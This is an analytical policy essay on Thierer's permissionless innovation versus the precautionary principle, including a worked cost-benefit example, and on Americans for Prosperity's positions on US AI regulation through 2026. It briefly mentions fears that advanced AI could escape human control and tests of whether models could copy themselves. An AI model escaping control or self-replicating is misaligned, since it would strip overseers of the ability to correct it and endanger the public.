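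The burden of proof matters so much because people are poor at predicting what a technology will do. When nobody can tell, its developer cannot prove that it is safe and a regulator cannot prove that it is dangerous, so whoever bears the burden loses. Assigning the burden therefore decides most hard cases in advance, and the sensible way to assign it is to ask which mistake would be worse. Thierer generally answers that needless restriction would be worse. That may well be true of most technologies, but to justify placing the burden on the regulator in a particular case, it has to be true of the technology in question.

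### What is left for government to do

Thierer says permissionless innovation is "not an absolutist position". He expects courts to keep hearing lawsuits over defective products and invasions of privacy, and the Federal Trade Commission to keep pursuing companies that deceive their customers. He would also allow new rules if a strict benefit-cost analysis supports them. He doesn't object to families or firms being cautious in their own affairs, but he opposes officials imposing the same caution on everyone.

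He also expects a large role for "soft law", meaning codes of conduct and best practices that officials work out with companies, because technology changes faster than legislation. In the 2017 talk, he says that Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist who starts from a much more cautious philosophy, reluctantly reached much the same conclusion.

Permissionless innovation differs from ex post liability, under which a company may release a product but must pay for the harm it does. Thierer partly credits the internet's success to Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields online services from liability for what their users post, and he doubts that today's internet would exist without it. In that case he favours less liability after the fact as well as less regulation beforehand, so victims may not always be able to sue under permissionless innovation.

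### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. This is a weak form of the principle because it does not require anyone to prove that a product is safe.

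A group of scientists and environmental campaigners drew up the stronger Wingspread Statement in Wisconsin in 1998. It calls for the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, to bear the burden of proof.

Thierer's definition fits only the strong form of the principle, and it goes beyond Wingspread. Under it, developers would have to prove that they will cause no harm to anyone, or even to "cultural norms" and traditions, a standard few people defend. Americans for Prosperity's *AI Action Plan* (2025), a submission to the White House, is equally hostile, describing the principle as a bias that "fixates on worst case outcomes". Thierer admitted in 2017 that precaution takes many forms and that critics sometimes make it sound more rigid than it is. This admission weakens his book, because its arguments work best against a rule that would stop nearly everything.

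In *Governing Philosophies in Technology Policy* (2021), Gilad Rosner of the IoT Privacy Forum and Vian Bakir of Bangor University object to this framing of the debate. According to *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, the Emotional AI Lab's summary of the paper, they think some policymakers in the United States and Britain present precaution as a hatred of machines to advance a libertarian agenda. They want officials to use the language of precaution openly, drop the caricature and admit that innovation does not always turn out well.

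They cite the European Union's draft law on AI as a counterexample to the idea that one must choose between innovation and regulation. The draft banned certain systems, such as those that manipulate people subliminally in harmful ways or give them social scores that count against them in unrelated settings. For many others, it relied on voluntary codes of conduct and duties to be open with users, tools that Thierer likes.

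The charge of caricature is fair when applied to Thierer's definition. But the summary's description of permissionless innovation as treating government regulation as "the enemy of innovation" is also a caricature, since Thierer keeps a good deal of regulation. The European draft shows that one law can combine both approaches, but not that it put the right systems in the right category. A defender of permissionless innovation could accept the combination and still think the list of restricted systems much too long.

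Defenders also reply that precaution creates risks. Thierer quotes the law professor Frank Cross, "there is no such thing as a risk-free lunch", and Cass Sunstein of Harvard, who warns against averting one catastrophe by steps that risk another. A ban on a new medicine, for instance, exposes patients to the disease. This objection is decisive against the strong form, because a regulator who had to prove that a ban would do no harm could never issue one. It is much weaker against the Rio version, which already calls for cost-effective measures. Releasing a technology also creates risks, so one has to compare them with the risks of banning it.

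### When Thierer would accept precaution

In the 2016 edition, Thierer says that precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible (physical rather than psychological), immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He thinks it generally makes no sense when a harm is improbable, intangible, distant or uncertain in timing, reversible and trivial.

He does not say that a harm must meet all five conditions, and his own examples suggest that it need not. He approves of restrictions on owning uranium and bazookas, but most people who wanted a bazooka would probably never fire it at anyone, so the harm from any one sale is not highly probable. He also accepts more caution about human cloning and genetic alteration, although many of the worries about them are distant and intangible. The sentence that introduces the conditions omits "highly probable", which appears only in the table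 that follows.

The difference matters for a harm that would be catastrophic and irreversible but whose probability and timing are unknown. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could escape human control and permanently damage humanity, and they disagree widely about how likely this is and when it might happen. Such a harm meets Thierer's conditions on severity and permanence. It fails his condition on timing, because he lists an "unclear timeline" among the reasons not to take precautions, and nobody knows whether it meets his condition on probability. He would settle doubtful cases by benefit-cost analysis, but that requires an estimate of the probability, which trial and error cannot safely provide when an error could be the catastrophe itself.

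Thierer calls his exception an "anti-catastrophe principle". Sunstein had used the same name in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* for a principle meant for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. Thierer's version requires high probability, so it would exclude the cases for which Sunstein designed his.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a new technology has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and yielding 10 units of benefit a year for ten years. It has a 10 per cent chance of causing a single loss and no benefit, after which its owner withdraws it. A regulator can allow its release at once or require a one-year test first.

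The average result is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. The safe case contributes 90 units (0.9 × 100) with immediate release but 81 (0.9 × 90) with the test, because everyone goes without the technology for a year. This delay lowers the average result by 9 units. The loss the test prevents on average depends on the size of the potential loss and how often the test catches the harmful case.

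| Loss in the harmful case | Release at once | Test that always catches the harm | Test that catches it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 units | 87 | 81 | 79.5 |
| 1,000 units | −10 | 81 | 31 |

If the loss is 30 units, Thierer is right. The expected loss is only 3 units, and even a perfect test would be worthwhile only if it took less than four months. If the loss is 1,000, immediate release is worse than never using the technology. Even a test that caught the harmful case only one time in ten would be better than immediate release, though the average result would remain negative.

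The chance of harm and the cost of delay are the same in both rows, and only the size of the loss differs. At those values, a perfect test is worth requiring once the loss exceeds 90 units. The result therefore depends on the premise about trial and error, particularly its assumption that people can bear the losses from error. Poor foresight matters less, because the regulator does not need a precise estimate of the chance of harm. With a loss of 1,000 units, a perfect test is worth requiring whenever that chance exceeds about 1 per cent.

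Thierer's benefit-cost analysis would give the right answer here, but his five conditions, applied literally, would not, since few people would call a 10 per cent chance "highly probable". Liability might also fail. If the company collected all the benefits but had only 50 units to pay damages, it would expect 85 from immediate release and 81 from testing, so it would skip the test.

Averages make most sense for bets that people can repeat, and nobody can repeat a bet after an irreversible catastrophe, which is a reason for more caution than the example's averages alone would justify. On the other hand, the example assumes that a useful test exists. If a year of study would reveal nothing, the delay gives up 9 units and prevents none of the loss, however large. Wildavsky's method can still help if the first trials are small enough to survive, such as a release to a few hundred users before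 a release to everyone.

### The default applied to advanced AI

Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, sees the same choice in the debate about AI. In the institute's *Weekend Interview* of March 2025, he said that permissionless innovation "is just about freedom" and called precaution the "mother, may I" approach. The London School of Economics' announcement of his lecture there, *Defending Technological Dynamism*, presents the two principles as rivals for the "policy default" in the AI age. In an essay on AI for the Technology Liberation Front, he grants that many hybrid approaches lie between them but considers the starting default crucial.

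A default is most useful when regulators know little about a technology and its mistakes do little harm. Much of AI probably fits that description. A company can sell a faulty photo-sorting program today and correct it next week, for example. For a system that might cause irreversible harm, the default matters less than how much evidence is needed to override it, and Thierer's five conditions and his benefit-cost analysis can lead to opposite conclusions about that.

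Delay could also let China get ahead. In comments to the US government, the R Street Institute (2025) argued that the release of a powerful model by the Chinese company DeepSeek had made the need for American leadership in AI clearer than ever. In the example with a loss of 1,000, immediate release would beat a perfect test only if falling behind caused a further loss of more than 91 units, which exceeds the technology's whole expected benefit of 90. The argument from competition is much stronger if a rival would release the same technology untested and the harm would reach everyone, because the test would then prevent nothing and the year's delay would still lose 9 units.

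## What the network has argued about AI regulation

Most of the network's public positions on AI rules come from Americans for Prosperity and its sister charity, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation. The earliest major one responded to President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, which, among other things, told the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models. The analyst James Czerniawski wrote that same day, in Americans for Prosperity's *President Biden's Executive Order on AI Reinforces His Administration's Hostility* (2023), that such broad oversight "risks hamstringing AI's promise to improve our lives". He approved of one part, which would help more highly skilled workers come to the United States.

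The Foundation objected mainly to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. It argued that any regulation of AI should come from Congress. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024) announced a suit for records showing why the administration had invoked emergency powers. The suit did not ask the court to overturn the order.

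The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have required companies building powerful general-purpose models to report every quarter on their training plans, security and safety test results, including tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The government would have kept the reports confidential, and nobody would have needed its approval to train or release a model.

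The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) called for the rule's withdrawal, saying it would add red tape, put trade secrets at risk and treat AI as an emergency when it wasn't one. The legal complaint is arguable, although the department was relying on a power to survey industries. The opposition is an odd application of permissionless innovation, because the rule left developers free to proceed and would have collected the sort of evidence that Adam Thierer says should come before any restriction. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the rule's basis.

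In May 2024 the group also asked a Senate committee to reject three bills on AI in elections. S. 2770 would have banned materially deceptive AI-generated audio and video of federal candidates. S. 3875 would have required a notice on political advertisements made substantially with AI. S. 3897 would have had a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for election officials. Americans for Prosperity argued in *AFP Urges Congress to Reject Misguided AI and Elections Legislation* (2024) that the three would "significantly chill core political speech". That worry is reasonable for the ban, since somebody has to decide what counts as deceptive, but weaker for the notice. It is hard to see how voluntary guidelines for officials would chill anyone's speech. None of the bills became law.

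California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care that models costing more than $100 million to train did not cause mass casualties or comparable harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summed up most of the required safeguards as having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In March 2025, Americans for Prosperity praised the veto and said the bill would have created "a massive bureaucracy". That was an exaggeration because, although a supervisory board remained, amendments had already removed a proposed new regulator (Fortune, 2024).

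Two of the network's grantees, Engine and TechFreedom, made a fuller case in a joint letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). The signatories objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse" and that the harms it aimed to prevent were "entirely theoretical". The first objection is serious because no developer can control everything users do, though the bill asked only for reasonable care. The second is weak because the bill was meant to prevent a disaster that has not happened yet.

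### The March 2025 comments

Americans for Prosperity (2025) gave its fullest account of what it wants in comments on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan. It counted more than 800 state proposals on AI made in under three months and called them "couched in fear of the technology". Like Thierer, it cited the Clinton administration's treatment of the early internet as the better model.

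That history leaves out some rules. In 1998 Congress required websites to get parents' permission before collecting personal data from children under 13. This rule was ex ante, meaning it applied before any harm occurred, and online commerce still boomed. The 1990s are therefore a good precedent for light regulation, but not for making no new rules.

The comments also ask the White House to push for a moratorium, a "learning period" in which Congress and regulators would come to understand AI before writing rules for it, but they do not say how long it should last. They cite as precedent the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which at first stopped states and cities from taxing internet access for three years. Congress kept extending the pause and made it permanent in 2016, which the comments say was correct, so it is a poor example of a temporary measure. The law also concerned taxes, not safety.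 Congress passed it in the same 1998 spending act as the children's privacy rule, so legislators evidently didn't think that pausing internet taxes required them to pause privacy regulation.

Regulatory sandboxes fit the idea of a learning period much better. In a sandbox, a regulator lets companies test products under relaxed rules and watches what happens. The comments credit the first Trump administration with a consumer finance programme that they date to 2016, the year before Trump took office. The idea is sound whoever had it, but a sandbox is not permissionless, because a company usually has to apply.

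The comments next recommend that every federal agency copy Operation Warp Speed, the crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines. The government committed billions of dollars in advance, and regulators still required trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. Warp Speed is a good argument for paying to make safety testing faster. AI companies could use something similar, but it would mean more government involvement than the rest of the comments suggest.

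The group warns Congress against restricting open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. It cites an estimate that open-source software of all kinds, not just AI, has created more than $8 trillion in value. Open models do let a small company build on a model without asking a large one. But the comments do not discuss the problem that a developer cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, which makes it harder to learn from error than with most software.

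The network favours ex post enforcement, which penalises harmful uses of AI after they occur. For most AI this is sensible. A bank that illegally rejects black applicants breaks the same law whether a clerk or a program makes the decision, and a court can order it to pay. The approach works less well if a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen. Punishing him would not undo the deaths, and the developer may have been the only other party able to prevent the attack.

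The comments' main evidence against precaution comes from nuclear power. They blame permitting barriers and regulation for the United States having "only a single new reactor licensed to completion" since it established the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about half a century ago. The number is wrong, because the commission licensed two new reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia in 2012, which entered service in 2023 and 2024. Those are the only two it has taken from first application to operation, but in the 1970s it also issued construction permits for more than a dozen reactors that utilities later finished, including three at Palo Verde in Arizona.

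The United States has built few new reactors in the last forty years, partly because of regulation. But two South Carolina utilities had licences for a pair of reactors and still abandoned them, partly built, in 2017 after costs soared and the contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. The group would have done better to point to the coal plants that ran in place of reactors, because their air pollution killed many people and is the kind of hidden harm that Thierer warns about.

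Brent Gardner, head of government affairs at Americans for Prosperity, praised the July 2025 Action Plan in *AFP Applauds White House Directive on AI* (2025) for removing "regulatory roadblocks" and embracing open-source development. He also urged Congress to write the plan into law, which was sensible given that the president had cancelled his predecessor's order on his first day in office.

### Two letters to Congress

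In 2026 the group turned to federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter dated 28 January, asks Congress to override "certain" state AI laws temporarily while it works out a national framework. The 43 signatories do not specify which laws or for how long. They argue that conflicting rules raise prices and hurt startups most, and that a few large states could set the standard for everyone. They add that existing laws would continue to apply.

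In a second letter, which Independent Women (2026) published on 24 March, 32 signatories urged Congress to adopt the legislative framework that the White House had just released. They accepted that states should continue to enforce laws on child protection, fraud and consumer protection. Unlike the January letter, this one does not mention a time limit.

| Relation to the network | January letter | March letter |
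|---|---|---|
| Part of it | Americans for Prosperity, the LIBRE Initiative, Concerned Veterans for America | Americans for Prosperity, the LIBRE Initiative |
| Confirmed grantee | Abundance Institute | Abundance Institute |
| Neither, so far as is known | 39 others | 29 others |

The last row includes trade associations such as NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association, whose members would save money if fewer states regulated them. It also includes many state think tanks, some of which may have received money from the network. Familiar names appear even among the independent signatories. Czerniawski signed both letters for the Consumer Choice Center, where he now works, and Thierer signed the first for the R Street Institute. The coalition is real, but it drew partly on existing relationships. According to Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI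 Preemption*, Americans for Prosperity led the January effort.

### What became of preemption

Congress had already rejected a much broader version. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers' Request to Oppose AI Preemption* describes a protest letter from 260 state legislators, including 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the provision. Alliance for the Future's *After Reconciliation* defended the provision, arguing that it would have preserved general laws on safety, privacy and child welfare.

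In December 2025, Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and took steps to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which later signed both letters, liked the order's aim but warned in *After AI Executive Order, Taxpayer Watchdog Calls for Congressionally Enacted National AI* that using federal funds as a weapon could damage federalism. The January letter praised Trump's "foresight" on AI and did not mention the order. Its request to Congress is consistent with the Foundation's 2023 view that presidents should not make AI policy alone, though the Foundation had been much more vocal about that when Biden was president.

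The task force soon won a case over Colorado's 2024 law, which required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that the Justice Department intervened two weeks later and that the court blocked enforcement within days. Colorado had repealed the law by July, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

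In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise in the House. Their draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would bar states from "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban would last three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In exchange, AI developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report accidents and submit to audits by licensed private organisations, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

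The auditors would judge whether a developer had done enough by asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the size and probability of each. This is a benefit-cost test, which Thierer accepts, and it does not require the proof of harmlessness that he objects to. NetChoice nonetheless objected that the audits could expose trade secrets. Two union presidents also opposed the draft, calling it a "giveaway to the AI industry". ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* noted that many observers expected the draft to fail.

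Americans for Prosperity appears to have made no public statement on AI rules since the March letter, and no other organisation in the network appears to have responded to the draft. This is a pity, because the draft offers the preemption Americans for Prosperity wants in return for the kind of ex ante duties it has opposed.

States have meanwhile kept legislating. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that they had retreated from sweeping bills and were passing narrower ones on chatbots that talk to children, employers' use of AI and preventing catastrophes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), plan many AI bills. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill must survive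 Trump's veto, which Londono thinks favours light regulation. A federal standard is therefore possible, but preemption on the terms of the January letter looks less likely than when the group wrote it.

### Is preemption top-down?

Although the network believes in bottom-up solutions, it is asking the federal government to overrule state legislatures on AI. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, objected to Trump's order on the grounds that states are "laboratories of democracy" and that national rules on seat belts and smoking began as state laws.

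The network could reply that its principle is about people rather than levels of government. To an engineer in Texas, a rule from Sacramento is as top-down as one from Washington, and she can't vote in California. The January letter argues something similar, saying that AI crosses state borders and that rules set by a few states undermine democratic accountability. The argument is strong for laws on how companies train models, because a developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state, but it is weak for laws on how AI is used. If Illinois regulates how employers there use AI to screen job applicants, the effects fall mostly on people in Illinois. The Obernolte-Trahan draft separates development from use in roughly this way, but the letters do not.

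The letter also responds that the pause would be temporary. But the precedent the group cites became permanent with the group's approval, and the March letter sets no time limit. Unless a pause has a firm end date, anyone who prefers no rules can prolong it by blocking the federal framework meant to replace it.

A pause on state laws would also cut off the best source of evidence on what AI rules cost and whether they work, which is a problem if the aim is to learn before regulating. Levy's account of states giving up broad bills for narrow ones suggests that legislators do learn, although they were partly responding to vetoes and industry pressure.

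### Koch, Inc.'s interest

Koch, Inc. stands to gain from some of what Americans for Prosperity wants. DeSmog's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* reports that the company's property arm has begun building data centres in cities such as Chicago and Atlanta. Koch also uses AI across its factories and sells oil and gas, and data centres need a lot of electricity. Much of the group's March 2025 submission is about energy, including faster permits for new supply. Neither the company nor the group replied to DeSmog's requests for comment.

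Koch's interest is clearest on energy. It explains less of the opposition to SB 1047 and the federal reporting rule, because both were aimed mainly at companies training the largest models, and Koch is not known to be one of them. The group also opposed regulation of all kinds long before AI data centres existed.

Writing on the group's behalf, Morrone (2026) argues in *President Trump is Right* that data-centre owners should pay for their own power and grid connections instead of passing the cost on through household electricity bills. He wants to let them generate electricity on site from "natural gas, or solar, or a combination of both". Making owners pay fits the network's long-standing opposition to corporate welfare. But on-site generation would also create new customers for gas, so the position does not show whether the network puts principle or profit first.

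### Waiting for proof of harm

Safety advocates say that frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, cannot be treated like ordinary products. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Washington Examiner in June 2026 that skipping independent audits of these models would be riskier than doing them. He also wanted states to keep leading on AI protections.

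Americans for Prosperity does not seem to have answered him. Its earlier replies to such worries were mostly dismissive. In a 2024 post for the group, Czerniawski warned against "giving into the doomer vision" and quoted an ally who described the concerns as a few billionaires "kept up at night by science fiction". Its newsletter *News round-up* mocked a report that a *Mission: Impossible* film had added to Biden's concern about AI. Science fiction is a bad reason to regulate, but the federal rule that the Foundation opposed called for companies to submit the results of real tests.

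The group's positions conflict here. It wants policymakers to understand AI before they regulate it, and its allies dismissed the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent as theoretical. But the Foundation fought the rule that would have collected test results, which are among the few ways to find out whether a model could cause a disaster before one happens.

Its best defence is that it objected to compulsion under an emergency law, not to sharing information. In 2024 the Foundation said that the government should "collaborate with the private sector" instead. Trump's 2026 order, mentioned in ArcaMax's report on the House draft, comes close to that suggestion by setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Voluntary reviews would avoid the legal problem and might work well with companies that want the government's confidence, but a company with alarming test results could still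 decline to take part.
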